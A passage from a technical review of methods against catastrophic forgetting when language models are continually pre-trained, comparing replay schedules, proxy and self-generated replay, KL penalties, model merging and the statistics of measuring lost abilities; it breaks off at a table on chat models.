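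The German results are more convincing. Replay on Demand used an average replay share of 24% and ended at a loss of 1.788 on German, compared with 1.813 for a fixed share of 32%. Forgetting was about the same, at 0.073 against 0.077 when measured by loss and 5.0 against 4.9 points when measured by accuracy. The method also did slightly better on German than training without replay, which reached 1.793, probably because it selects the most useful new texts as well.

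Replay on Demand also spread the remaining damage more evenly. It narrowed the gaps between categories of old text by about three fifths, compared with about a fifth for fixed replay at 32%. It sampled the most vulnerable kinds of web text up to 2.1 times as often as sampling in proportion to their share of the replay data would have. The correlation between a category's vulnerability and how heavily the method sampled it was 0.88 in this run, and weaker but positive in all the other settings.

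The improvement seems to depend on letting the amount of replay vary from batch to batch. When Thede and colleagues kept the replay share fixed and used the scores only to choose which old texts to replay, the results were about as good as with random selection. Using the scores to choose new texts as well improved adaptation, but forgetting fell substantially only when old and new texts competed for the same places, even though the average replay share stayed the same.

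### Where loss and accuracy disagree

The results for Qwen3.5-9B on German are less favourable. This is the full comparison:

| Qwen3.5-9B, German | Replay share | Loss on German | Loss-based forgetting | Accuracy lost (points) | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 2.164 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No replay | 0% | 1.793 | 0.420 | 10.8 | 12.4 |
| Fixed replay | 17% | 1.796 | 0.035 | 5.2 | 12.4 |
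| Fixed replay | 32% | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 | 12.4 |
| Fixed replay | 65% | 1.867 | 0.007 | 2.9 | 12.4 |
| Max replay | 65% | 1.813 | 0.005 | 3.0 | 24.6 |
| Merging, λ = 0.2 | – | 2.044 | 0.021 | 0.1 | 12.4 |
| Merging, λ = 0.4 | – | 1.938 | 0.091 | 0.6 | 12.4 |
| Merging, λ = 0.6 | – | 1.853 | 0.188 | 2.0 | 12.4 |
| Merging, λ = 0.8 | – | 1.809 | 0.292 | 5.1 | 12.4 |
| Replay on Demand | 16% | 1.790 | 0.028 | 6.1 | 12.4 |

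Replay on Demand had the lowest loss on German, but accuracy on old abilities fell by 6.1 points, compared with 3.9 under 32% fixed replay. The larger amount of replay doesn't fully explain the difference, because accuracy fell by only 5.2 points under 17% fixed replay. In the four-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy also fell more under Replay on Demand (10.7 points) than under 17% fixed replay (9.0 points).

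Part of the reason may be that Qwen's training data are unpublished, so the replay text came from Nemotron's data, where a rise in loss is a weaker sign of what Qwen has forgotten. The loss-based measure also suits Replay on Demand unusually well. The method replays the old texts whose loss has risen most above the base model's, and the measure adds up the same kind of rise on held-out text from the same sources. Test accuracy is a more independent check, and on the Qwen models it was higher with a fixed replay share for German.

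### Model merging as a cheap alternative

The merging rows in the table involve no replay at all. Thede and colleagues took the model trained only on German and averaged its weights with those of the base model:

θ_merged = (1 − λ) · θ_base + λ · θ_German

At λ = 0.6, a weight that training had moved from 2.00 to 2.30 ends up at 2.18. Meta-experience replay moves the weights back in the same way, but it does so repeatedly during training, while merging does it once at the end. Merging takes almost no compute, so a developer can try many values of λ on the same pair of models.

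Merging protects old abilities poorly when forgetting is measured by loss. At λ = 0.8, the merged model adapted about as well as the model trained with 32% replay, but its forgetting was 0.292, compared with 0.019 for the replay model. The figures roughly follow the rule that forgetting grows with the square of the distance from the base model. Doubling that distance, by raising λ from 0.2 to 0.4, multiplied forgetting by a little over four, from 0.021 to 0.091.

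Merging looks much better when measured by accuracy. The model merged at λ = 0.6 kept 84% of the improvement on German and lost only 2.0 points on old abilities, beating 65% fixed replay on both measures. On Nemotron, the model merged at the same λ also lost fewer points than the one trained with the highest fixed replay share, but it adapted less well.

The tests may overstate how well merging works, because all of them are multiple choice and compare only the listed answers. Ruscio and colleagues found that a model that has started to favour irrelevant tokens can still rank those answers correctly, and its poor loss may show up only when it writes freely. Still, merging is a strong enough baseline that a new replay method should have to beat it. A developer could also combine the two by merging a model trained with replay into its base model, but this comparison doesn't include that combination.

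### Cost, and schedules from smaller models

Thede and colleagues matched the number of training tokens across methods, but not the compute. Running a model over a text takes about a third of the compute of training on it, so scoring two candidates for every text in the batch adds about two thirds to the compute of a run. Training the specialist takes another full run, unless a suitable one already exists. With that run included, Replay on Demand takes about 2.7 times the compute of one run with fixed replay, which is enough for full runs at two different replay shares and some short trials. Not having to tune the share therefore saves little compute, if any.

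A smaller model can do much of this work. Thede and colleagues recorded the batches that the method chose for one model and trained a larger model on the same batches in the same order. All the results are for German:

| Model | Training | Loss on German | Loss-based forgetting | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% fixed replay | 1.807 | 0.019 | 3.9 |
| | Its own schedule | 1.790 | 0.028 | 6.1 |
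| | Schedule from the 4B model | 1.795 | 0.019 | 5.2 |
| Nemotron-30B | 32% fixed replay | 1.818 | 0.130 | 2.3 |
| | Schedule from the 12B model | 1.805 | 0.076 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 32% fixed replay | 1.753 | 0.027 | 4.4 |
| | Schedule from the 4B model | 1.751 | 0.024 | 5.0 |

The borrowed schedules gave slightly better adaptation than fixed replay in all three models but lost slightly more accuracy. The increase in model size is also smaller than it looks, because the two largest models use only about three billion of their parameters for each token.

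The nine-billion-parameter model did at least as well with the small model's schedule as with its own. Reusing the small model's schedule saves compute, but the result makes it unclear how much the method needs to respond to the particular model. A preset schedule that starts without replay and slowly adds it might work equally well. Training on the recorded texts in random order would show whether their timing matters.

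Thede and colleagues ran every condition once and warn against reading much into small differences. Three versions of the method on Qwen3.5-9B, including one that used a smaller specialist, lost 4.7, 5.2 and 6.1 points, so a one-point difference between methods could easily be chance. In every setting, though, forgetting was much lower than with no replay.

### Scheduling each text with spaced repetition

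Spaced Repetition Training, the method in *When to Review* (August 2026), gives each text its own replay schedule. The scheduling rule comes from SuperMemo-2, a program for human learners that shows a flashcard less often the better someone remembers it.

The training program stores four numbers for each text: the current interval in training steps, the step at which the text is next due, the number of successful reviews in a row, and an "ease factor" E, which starts at 2.5. When the text appears in a batch, the program turns the model's perplexity on it into a quality score q from 0 to 5. A perplexity below 50 earns a 5, and one of 5,000 or more earns a 0. The ease factor then changes to

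E ← max(1.3, E + 0.1 − (5 − q) · (0.08 + 0.02 · (5 − q)))

If the score q is below 3, the review fails and the text is due again at the next step. The interval is one step after the first success and six after the second. Each later success multiplies the interval by the ease factor E, and the result is rounded up. A text that always scores 4 keeps its ease factor of 2.5, so its first four intervals are 1, 6, 15 and 38 steps. Each batch consists of 20% old texts and 80% new ones, both drawn at random from those that are due.

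Unlike Replay on Demand, this rule scores a text by how well the model predicts it now, without comparing that with how well the base model predicted it. If perplexity on a text rises from 5 to 20, the loss has increased by 1.39. This is severe forgetting and would put the text near the top of Replay on Demand's ranking, but Spaced Repetition Training still gives it the best possible score and postpones its next review.

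The researchers tested the method on TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained the models on recent changes to Wikipedia, replayed older versions of the articles, and asked 500 multiple-choice questions about each:

| Accuracy (%) | TinyLlama, old facts | TinyLlama, new facts | Llama 3B, old facts | Llama 3B, new facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.3 | 13.1 | 50.2 | 39.8 |
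| No replay | 11.7 | 17.0 | 43.0 | 42.4 |
| Uniform replay, 20% | 25.2 | 13.6 | 46.2 | 39.8 |
| Spaced repetition, 20% | 49.0 | 20.2 | 51.6 | 42.4 |

At face value, scheduling nearly doubled TinyLlama's accuracy on old facts compared with uniform replay, which samples old texts at random. Scheduling took only 3.5% more time.

There are good reasons to doubt that the schedule caused this. Training made about one pass over 31,729 new texts, so a 20% replay share allowed only about 7,900 reviews of the 31,729 old ones. Most old texts never appeared, and few could appear twice. Nearly all the old texts were due for review from the first few steps, so the program must have been picking mostly at random among those it had not yet shown, which is very close to uniform replay.

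The scores also vary strangely with the replay share. With spaced repetition, TinyLlama correctly answered 49.6% of the questions on old facts at a 20% share, but only 23.4% at 35% and 27.4% at 95%. At 95%, the model trains almost entirely on old articles, so its accuracy on them should not be so much lower than at 20%.

Many of TinyLlama's scores are below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four options, and with 500 questions, a score of 11.7% is far too low to be chance. Outdated knowledge could explain low scores on new facts if the old answer is among the options, but it can't explain why accuracy on old facts fell to 11.7% after training without replay. A model that had switched to the new answers would have scored higher than 17.0% on the new facts. The model may have stopped answering in a form that the scoring program accepts, or it may have chosen one letter far more often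 than the others.

A separate check used perplexity, which doesn't depend on the model choosing an option. On short factual statements from an older public benchmark, the three-billion-parameter model's average perplexity rose from 2,112 to 6,209 after training without replay, but only to 2,785 with spaced repetition. This supports the claim that the method reduces forgetting, but it doesn't show whether the schedule itself helps, because the comparison leaves out uniform replay.

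### When uniform replay did worse than none

The most surprising result in *When to Review* concerns general abilities. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took three tests of knowledge and reasoning after each kind of training:

| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.5 | 53.9 | 77.6 |
| No replay | 51.4 | 44.3 | 38.8 |
| Uniform replay | 50.0 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| Spaced repetition | 57.8 | 52.6 | 76.7 |

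After training with uniform replay, the model scored 6.8% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, compared with 38.8% without replay. The researchers suggest that unscheduled replay may interfere with reasoning, but they did not test this.

It seems more likely that the model stopped giving answers in the right form than that it lost the ability to reason. On MMLU, which is multiple choice, uniform replay and no replay differ by only 1.4 points. The collapse is on GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution, and on BBH. Llama-3-Chinese-8B showed a similar split, with scores near zero on simple arithmetic and almost normal scores on multiple-choice tests.

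The starting model makes such a breakdown more likely. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had already learned to follow instructions and format its answers before it was trained on raw text again. The replayed texts were also raw, so they could not preserve its ability to answer questions. A developer who updates an instruction-tuned model should include instruction examples in the replay, or train the base model and repeat the fine-tuning afterwards.

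This doesn't explain why spaced repetition avoided the collapse using the same raw texts. Each condition had only one training run, and the error margins in the paper reflect repeated testing of the same model. One run that went wrong could have produced both low scores. The code and data are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check. The researchers could start by reading the answers, or by scoring them with a program that accepts other formats.

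The result is therefore weak evidence against uniform replay for base models. Ibrahim et al., Abbes et al. and Thede et al. all found that random replay reduced forgetting in much longer runs.

### Other signals

Some methods adjust the training data using other measurements. *Velocitune*, by Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), tracks how far each source still is from a target:

V = (ℓ_now − ℓ_target) / (ℓ_start − ℓ_target)

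The target for each source is the loss that a scaling law predicts for the end of training, based on a trial run over about half the data. Every 150 steps, the program multiplies each source's share by e^V and rescales the shares to add up to one. V is higher for sources that have made less progress toward their targets, so those sources get more text. If a source's loss has risen above its starting point, V is 1, the same as for a source that has made no progress, whether the forgetting is mild or severe.

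Luo and colleagues trained CodeLlama-7B on mathematical text, with some general text and code as replay, and varied the proportions during training. Compared with a fixed mixture, this method raised the average score by 1.6 points in mathematics and 3.8 in programming. But it also raised the share of general text and code from about 5% to 13%. When the researchers used the method's average proportions throughout a run, mathematics improved by 2.3 points and programming by 1.1. Better proportions therefore account for the whole gain in mathematics and under a third of the gain in programming. The rest of the programming gain may come from the timing of the changes. However, only HumanEval improved over the original mixture, and the score on MBPP, the other programming test, fell slightly.

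*Data Mixing Agent* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate network with 2.1 million parameters to set the mixture. The network learned from 384 trial runs with small models, using their results on general knowledge and mathematics questions as feedback. Yang and colleagues then used it to teach mathematics to a three-billion-parameter model. The model averaged 47.0% over 12 tests, compared with 44.0% for a fixed mixture chosen from small runs and 38.5% for mathematics without replay. The trial runs took about 2,000 GPU hours, slightly more than the main run, but the same network also worked for other models and for code. The researchers warn that it may do worse in fields further from mathematics, such as medicine.

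An earlier paper, *Adaptive Memory Replay for Continual Learning* (2024), treats choosing which old data to replay as a bandit problem, in which a program tries several options and shifts towards the ones that work. The method offsets the extra computation by training on slightly less new data.

FOREVER, from Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), schedules replay by the size of the weight updates. One "day" is the total distance the weights move in the first 24 steps, and replay takes place after 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30 such days. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 50.6% after a series of tasks with this schedule, compared with 49.0% with an earlier method based on human forgetting. The experiments fine-tuned only small add-on matrices, using just 1,000 examples per task. Distance also doesn't fully predict damage, because a short move in a sensitive direction can do more harm than a long one elsewhere.

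These methods differ on when replay is most useful. Replay on Demand starts with none and adds it later. Yang and colleagues' network starts with plenty of old text, reduces it, then increases it again. In a test of FOREVER on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, frequent early replay scored 42.5%, evenly spaced replay 40.9% and mostly late replay 37.2%, all with the same amount of replay. The weights change fastest at the start of each short task, which may make early replay more valuable there than in a run over billions of tokens. A direct test would train the same base model three times on the same old and new texts, with the same learning-rate schedule, and place the replay early, evenly or late.

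## Replay when the original training data are unavailable

Most developers who continue pre-training an open model don't have its original training data, so they can't replay it. Similar public text has worked well as a substitute in models of about eight billion parameters, although ordinary training on it can itself cause forgetting. Text generated by the base model avoids this problem in principle, but most tests so far have used much smaller models.

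### Open weights without open data

Meta and Alibaba publish the weights of their Llama and Qwen models but not the training text, so other developers cannot replay it. Owodunni and Kumar (2025), in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, point out that replay also takes a lot of compute when a model covers many languages, even if public text exists for all of them. Google trained Gemma 3 on more than 140 languages. If a 12-billion-token run used 10% of its tokens for replay and divided them equally among 140 languages, each language would get fewer than nine million tokens.

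### How substitute text can pull a model away

Native replay keeps a model near its starting point because the base model is already near the lowest point of the loss on its own training text, so the gradient term g · d in the earlier approximation is close to zero. Thede and colleagues point out that this term doesn't vanish for proxy text. The base model can still lower its loss on the proxy text by learning it, which moves the model away from its starting point.

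An invented one-parameter example shows the effect. The base model has a = 0, the old loss is 5a², and the new loss is ½(a − 1)². The loss on the proxy text has the same curvature as the old loss but is lowest at a = 0.3.

| Replay share | Old loss with native replay | Old loss with proxy replay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 10% | 1.12 | 1.99 |
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.66 |

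Proxy replay at a 50% share still removes 87% of the damage, but no share can bring the old loss below 0.45, its value at a = 0.3.

Proxy replay helps when the new text does a lot of damage, but it may hurt when the new text does little or none. Suppose the new text has no effect on a second parameter, b, while the loss on the proxy text is lowest at b = 0.3. Without replay, b stays at zero, but with proxy replay it drifts to 0.3 if training lasts long enough.

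### Native and proxy replay compared

Thede and colleagues replayed the same collection of text, from Nvidia's Nemotron training data, to two models. For Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 it was native replay, and for Qwen3.5-9B it was proxy replay. The table shows their runs with fixed replay shares:

| New text | Replay share | Native: loss-based forgetting | Native: accuracy lost (points) | Proxy: loss-based forgetting | Proxy: accuracy lost (points) |
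|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0% | 0.553 | 12.2 | 0.571 | 14.7 |
| Legal | 10% | 0.125 | 6.7 | 0.075 | 7.0 |
| Legal | 20% | 0.082 | 5.5 | 0.044 | 5.5 |
| Legal | 50% | 0.024 | 3.6 | 0.016 | 3.7 |
| German | 0% | 0.407 | 9.6 | 0.420 | 10.8 |
| German | 17% | 0.122 | 6.7 | 0.035 | 5.2 |
| German | 32% | 0.077 | 4.9 | 0.019 | 3.9 |
| German | 65% | 0.051 | 2.9 | 0.007 | 2.9 |

Proxy replay preserved Qwen's accuracy about as well as native replay preserved Nemotron's. The two models differ in size and design, and each figure comes from a single run, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, the results give no sign that using someone else's data makes replay much less effective.

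The loss figures are less trustworthy. Without replay, loss-based forgetting was almost the same in both models. With replay, it was much lower in Qwen, although replay mostly protected Qwen's accuracy no better than the other model's. The extra gradient term would produce this pattern, because Qwen was learning the Nemotron text, which would offset some of the forgetting on held-out text from the same collection.

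Thede and colleagues also measured how well each base model predicted the replay text before further training. In the German experiments, Qwen3.5-9B had a loss of 1.02 and Nemotron 0.90. The gap was widest on multilingual text, at 1.51 against 1.08, and smaller on reasoning and mathematics, at 0.60 against 0.49. They conclude that Qwen fits this text less well, but the two models split text into tokens differently, so their losses per token aren't strictly comparable. Training Qwen on the proxy text alone and measuring how far its loss falls would be a more direct check.

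The clearest weakness of Replay on Demand, which picks old texts by how far their loss has risen, was in reasoning. When Qwen3.5-9B learned German with this method, it kept its factual knowledge about as well as with fixed replay, but its accuracy on reasoning and mathematics fell by about 6 points, compared with about 10 without replay. It also lost more than with fixed replay on multilingual tests, many of which are translated reasoning problems.

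Thede and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between the proxy text and Qwen's own training data. The mismatch can't be the whole explanation, because fixed replay drew on the same text and preserved more reasoning. How the method uses the text probably matters too. If Qwen gets better at predicting a mathematics textbook while its ability to solve problems declines, the textbook's score falls and the method stops replaying it. Fixed replay avoids this problem by sampling at random, so it is the safer choice with proxy text.

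Llama-3-SynE, which also relied on proxy replay, is another encouraging case, although its low learning rate may have helped.

### Text from the base model

A language model can also produce its own replay text. Marek and colleagues use a simple procedure that needs no stored documents and no written prompts:

1. Give a frozen copy of the base model only the marker that opens a document.
2. Draw the next token at random, using exactly the probabilities that the model assigns.
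3. Add it to the text and repeat until the text reaches a fixed length.

The second step matters because always choosing the most likely token would produce a narrow range of texts. Sampling from the model's full probability distribution produces common and rare kinds of text in the proportions the model has learned.

The procedure also works on at least one instruction-tuned model. When Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the opening marker, it wrote texts that resembled ordinary training documents. The first three were a report on a randomised trial, an essay about Cinderella and a Python program. This is useful because instruction-tuned models learn to write answers but often not questions, and a developer would struggle to write prompts that cover everything in the original training data.

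A model that generates its own replay text can only replay what it can reproduce. Wang and colleagues, in a theoretical analysis of how models learn facts, note that generated replay requires more of the model than stored text does. Random samples will also contain few examples of rare subjects. If a subject makes up one token in a million of the model's output, a billion generated tokens will include only about a thousand on that subject, and some of those will be wrong.

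*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) notes that prompts can direct the generated samples towards abilities a developer wants to protect, such as chat, instruction following and reasoning. The report describes a model built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, whose instruction data are public. Its developers mixed some of those data with text generated by the unmodified Nemotron model. Because this combines native and self-generated replay, it doesn't show how well generated text would work alone.

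### Next-token loss and KL divergence

Once a developer has some replay text, there are two ways to train on it. The usual way is the next-token loss. The other is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the base model. At each position in the text, it is

KL = Σᵥ p_base(v) · log(p_base(v) / p_new(v))

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models make the same predictions and positive otherwise.

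Suppose that only three words can follow a certain phrase. The base model gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but in the proxy text they follow it 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. The gradient on each word's score is the model's current probability minus the target. At the first training step, this gives:

| Replay method | Gradients on the three scores |
|---|---|
| Next-token loss on proxy text | +0.4, 0, −0.4 on average |
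| Next-token loss on self-generated text | 0 on average, but −0.4, +0.3, +0.1 each time the first word occurs |
| KL divergence on either text | Exactly 0 |

The next-token loss on proxy text starts to change the model's predictions at once, even before the new text has done any damage. On self-generated text, these changes cancel out on average because the model generates each word with the probability it assigns to that word. They don't cancel within a small batch, so training is noisier. The KL penalty avoids both problems because its target is the base model's full set of probabilities.

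This is why the KL penalty can work with any text. The text only provides contexts in which to compare the two models, and in every context the penalty is lowest when the trained model's predictions match the base model's. The choice of text still matters, because a penalty computed only on English news would do little to protect the model's knowledge of Fortran. The penalty preserves the base model's mistakes as well as its knowledge.

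Marek and colleagues compared these options in a 205-million-parameter model. They pre-trained it on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages and then trained it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. The KL penalty caused the least forgetting and worked as well on self-generated text as on the original web pages. The next-token loss was only slightly worse.

### When proxy replay increased forgetting

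The largest model that Marek and colleagues tested was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They taught it Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, using about 200,000 programs with descriptions. They used training data from OLMo 3, a fully open model, as proxy text. They measured forgetting as the fall in average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, science and common sense.

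The model forgot almost nothing with the KL penalty, whether the replay text came from OLMo 3's data or from the model itself. With the next-token loss on the OLMo data, it forgot more than it did without replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that the next-token loss forced the model to learn another new kind of text besides Verilog.

This seems to contradict the results for Qwen, where proxy replay with the same kind of loss prevented most of the fall in accuracy at the higher shares. Three differences may explain it:

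- **Damage from the new text.** Qwen trained on about 12 billion tokens and lost 10.8 to 14.7 points without replay. The Verilog dataset was far smaller, so there was probably less damage for replay to prevent.
- **The starting model.** Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had already learned to follow instructions. Training it on raw documents may have undone some of that, while Qwen3.5-9B was a base model.
- **The weight of replay.** In their experiment with the 205-million-parameter model, Marek and colleagues gave the replay loss ten times the weight of the new loss, which is equivalent to a replay share of 91%. If they used a similar weight for Verilog, the pull of the proxy text would have been much stronger than at a share of 10% or 20%.

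The Qwen experiments are the closer match for training a base model of about eight billion parameters on billions of tokens of new text, and they support ordinary proxy replay as a reasonable default. The Verilog result is a stronger warning for anyone who gives an instruction-tuned model a short round of further training.

Before the main run, a developer can check whether proxy text is harmful by briefly training the base model on it alone, then lowering the learning rate again and testing the model. If old abilities still decline, the developer should try different text or the KL penalty.

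### The cost at eight billion parameters

Self-generated replay has had some testing on models with eight billion parameters. *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) applies it to models including R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model. The method samples text from the model without a prompt and adds an ordinary next-token loss on that text during fine-tuning. The samples often contain the word "Wait", which is typical of the model's reasoning. Generated text can therefore preserve behaviour that a model learned after pre-training, which public web text would not contain. However, these tests used fine-tuning, which changes a model much less than continual pre-training on billions of tokens.

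Generating the replay text takes little compute. A 12-billion-token run with a 10% replay share needs 1.2 billion tokens of it. If one GPU generates 10,000 tokens per second, that takes about 33 hours, or less with several GPUs.

Storing predictions for the KL penalty is harder. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, each position in the text takes 256 kilobytes, so 1.2 billion tokens take about 307 terabytes. Thede and colleagues considered a KL version of their method but didn't test it, because it would have required storing or recomputing these predictions. Their own method stores one number per 4,096-token sequence.

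Recomputing the base model's predictions during training is probably the better option. The frozen base model takes up about 16 gigabytes of memory. If replay makes up 10% of the tokens, running the base model over them adds only about 3% to the compute of the run. The extra memory and compute are therefore weak reasons to avoid the KL penalty when the replay share is fixed. The lack of evidence is a bigger problem, and training the same eight-billion-parameter base model on billions of tokens with each loss would help.

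### Methods that use no old text

Some methods try to limit forgetting without replay, by changing the training objective or restricting which weights can change. Model merging also needs none of the original training data, and it did well on multiple-choice tests in experiments by Thede and colleagues.

*Mix-CPT* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the base model's predictions on the new text itself. If the base model gives "liver" 50% and "kidney" 20%, but the next word in the text is "kidney", the method swaps the two probabilities and leaves the others unchanged. It then trains the model to match the result, alongside the usual next-token loss. This teaches the model the right word while disturbing its other predictions less.

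When Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on mathematical text, ordinary continual pre-training lowered its average score across five areas from 45.9 to 43.6, while Mix-CPT raised it to 48.0. But Mix-CPT also adds general instruction data to the mixture, which probably acts as proxy replay. Across six experiments with Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, adding this data raised the average by 3.2 points over ordinary training, and swapping predictions raised it by another 1.0.

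**LayRA.** Owodunni and Kumar freeze most of the model and train small added matrices, known as LoRA adapters, in the first ten and last two layers. They also train the input and output vectors for each token. Their reasoning is that the middle layers of a multilingual model work mostly in English, so a new language should need changes mainly at the two ends. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 1.2 billion tokens of Swahili and tested it on XCOPA, a test of common-sense reasoning:

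| Accuracy on XCOPA (%) | English | Spanish | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87.0 | 81.4 | 55.0 |
| All weights trained | 72.0 | 57.4 | 66.8 |
| Adapters in every layer | 88.0 | 70.6 | 66.2 |
| LayRA | 87.0 | 69.6 | 64.6 |

LayRA kept all of the model's English accuracy but lost nearly 12 points in Spanish. Ordinary adapters in every layer did slightly better in all three languages, so this test doesn't support LayRA's choice of layers. LayRA did better in most of the other comparisons, though. Adapters don't always reduce forgetting. In Marek and colleagues' mathematics experiment, a model trained with adapters learned less and forgot more than one with all its weights trained.

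*TFGN* (Ganguli, 2026) adds about 950 million parameters to Llama 3.1 8B and trains the result on a billion tokens each of prose, Python and mathematics in turn. After the last stage, perplexity on prose and Python averaged only 0.7% higher than right after the model had trained on each. This figure leaves out any damage to Llama's original abilities during the first stage, when all the weights could change. The only ordinary training run at this size started from random weights, so it doesn't show how much the pretrained Llama would have forgotten without the method. Ganguli ran each experiment once, and outsiders can't check the result from the paper because the mechanism and code are available only under a confidentiality agreement.

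## What replay leaves unprotected at about eight billion parameters

Replay protects the abilities that the replayed text exercises, and a test detects losses only in the abilities it measures. For models of about eight billion parameters, most published results are average scores on tests of English knowledge, mathematics and programming. There is far less evidence on refusals, instruction following, other languages or the effect of many updates in a row.

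### What "no forgetting" would have to mean

A literal claim of "no forgetting" means that the new model does at least as well as the base model on every possible prompt, and no finite test can establish that. If one prompt in 10,000 depends on an ability the model has lost, a random sample of 500 prompts has only a 5% chance of including such a prompt, and a sample of 14,000 has a 75% chance. Benchmarks aren't random samples of what people ask, so they can miss a lost ability entirely.

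For others to be able to check a claim, the developer has to name the abilities it covers, a test for each, and the largest drop they will accept. Each test needs enough questions to rule out a larger drop. Reporting "no significant decline" is much weaker, because a small test will often miss even a large decline.

Chen and colleagues tested Llama-3-SynE only in Chinese and English, so its ability in a third language could have declined, as Llama 3.1 8B's Spanish did when Owodunni and Kumar trained it on Swahili. The Llama-3-8B medical model has no published scores for general ability after its medical training. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell even in German runs where its loss on old text hardly rose.

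### Noise in the Llama-3-SynE scores

Whether the differences in score between Llama-3-SynE and Llama 3 8B are real depends partly on the number of questions in each test. If each test is a random sample from a large pool of similar questions, and the two models' answers are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / N )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and N is the number of questions. About 95% of the time, the true difference lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one.

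| Test | Questions | Before | After | Change | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | About 14,000 | 66.60 | 65.19 | −1.4 | 0.6 | −2.5 to −0.3 |
| MBPP | 500 | 47.00 | 45.60 | −1.4 | 3.2 | −7.6 to +4.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 36.59 | 42.07 | +5.5 | 5.4 | −5.1 to +16.0 |

The new model answered nearly 200 fewer MMLU questions correctly. This fall is probably real, because two equally good models would differ this much only about once in 80 comparisons. On MBPP, the new model solved seven fewer problems, which is compatible with either a serious loss of programming ability or a gain. It solved nine more on HumanEval, which could also easily be chance. The programming scores therefore can't show that the model kept its old ability.

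Lucky guesses also make the fall on MMLU look smaller than it is. If a model picks evenly at random among four options on some questions and answers the rest correctly, the share it answers without guessing is (4 × accuracy − 1) / 3. Harmon and colleagues use this share as an upper limit on how much a model could forget. By this estimate, the share was 55.5% for Llama 3 8B and 53.6% for Llama-3-SynE, a net relative loss of about 3.4%.

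These intervals account only for the choice of questions. Chen and colleagues report a single full run, and a second run of the same recipe might score a little higher or lower.

### Comparing the models question by question

The calculation above treats the two models as strangers, although one started as a copy of the other. If their answers on MMLU were really unrelated, about 45% of the questions would change from right to wrong or back. Two closely related models should agree much more often than that, which makes a paired comparison more precise. Let G be the number of questions that only the new model answers correctly, and L the number that only the base model answers correctly. The size of the change in standard errors is then approximately

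z = (G − L) / √(G + L)

If 15% of the MMLU answers switched between right and wrong, the model would gain about 950 correct answers and lose about 1,150, and the net fall would be 4.3 standard errors instead of 2.5. The same net fall is clearer when fewer answers switch.

Comparing the models' results problem by problem could change the conclusion for HumanEval. The net gain of nine problems would just reach the usual 5% threshold for significance if the new model solved 13 new problems and lost four old ones, but it would be well within chance if the model solved 23 and lost 14. For MBPP, the net loss of seven would be significant only if no more than nine of the 500 problems had changed, so a bigger programming test would help more. Chen and colleagues released their model, so anyone can count these changes.

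Pairing also shows losses that gains offset in the net score. In the MMLU example, the new model missed 1,150 questions that the base model had answered correctly, or 8.2% of the test, although its score fell by only 1.4 points. Harmon and colleagues' proposed correction for guessing would attribute about 540 of those losses to luck. The remaining 600 or so would be about 8% of the answers the base model really knew.

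That correction assumes that the model's guesses before and after training are independent. A model that tends to pick the same option when unsure would often repeat its guess, so fewer answers would flip by chance and the correction would understate forgetting. Random sampling of the model's output has the opposite effect, making forgetting look larger. Harmon and colleagues drew answers at a temperature of 0.6, so the same model can answer the same question differently each time. If it gets a question right 70% of the time, it will go from right to wrong between two attempts 21% of the time without any training. A simple control is to test the base model twice and subtract the flips between the two attempts.

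### Losses behind stable averages

Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 pairs of models before and after further training, on 12 benchmarks with nearly 100 subject areas. Continual pre-training on code or mathematics produced few gains outside the specialty, so little offset the losses in an average score. Losses were easier to miss after other kinds of training. For example, when developers trained base models to write out their reasoning, the models gained many correct answers in mathematics and logic but lost a moderate number on general knowledge and a large number on culture, so a single average over all the tests would mostly have shown the gains.

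*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) also counts gained and lost answers separately, and warns about averaging over repeated training runs. If one run of a recipe loses six points in science and none in common sense, and a second run does the reverse, averaging each ability over the two runs gives a worst drop of three points, although each model lost six points in one ability. A developer who will release one model should find the worst drop within each run, then average those drops.

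Question-level results also weaken the case for model merging, which preserved accuracy well in the Replay on Demand experiments. Harmon and colleagues averaged the weights of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with those of its base model and found that even a small contribution from the base made the merged model perform worse than the code model. Unlike the tests in Replay on Demand, theirs require the model to write out its reasoning before its answer.

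The few-shot format could also hide weaker instruction following in Llama-3-SynE. Chen and colleagues put five solved examples before each MMLU question. In Harmon and colleagues' tests of code models, such examples partly restored the models' answers.

### What happens to a chat model

A chat model has gone through further training after pre-training, which taught it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and stop when it has answered. Continual pre-training on raw text can undo some of this. An early test appears in Li and Lee (2024), *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat on one billion tokens of Traditional Chinese without replay. The table also includes Llama-2-7b, the base model from which Meta made the chat model:

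| | Base model | Chat model | Chat model after Chinese training |
|---|---|---|---|
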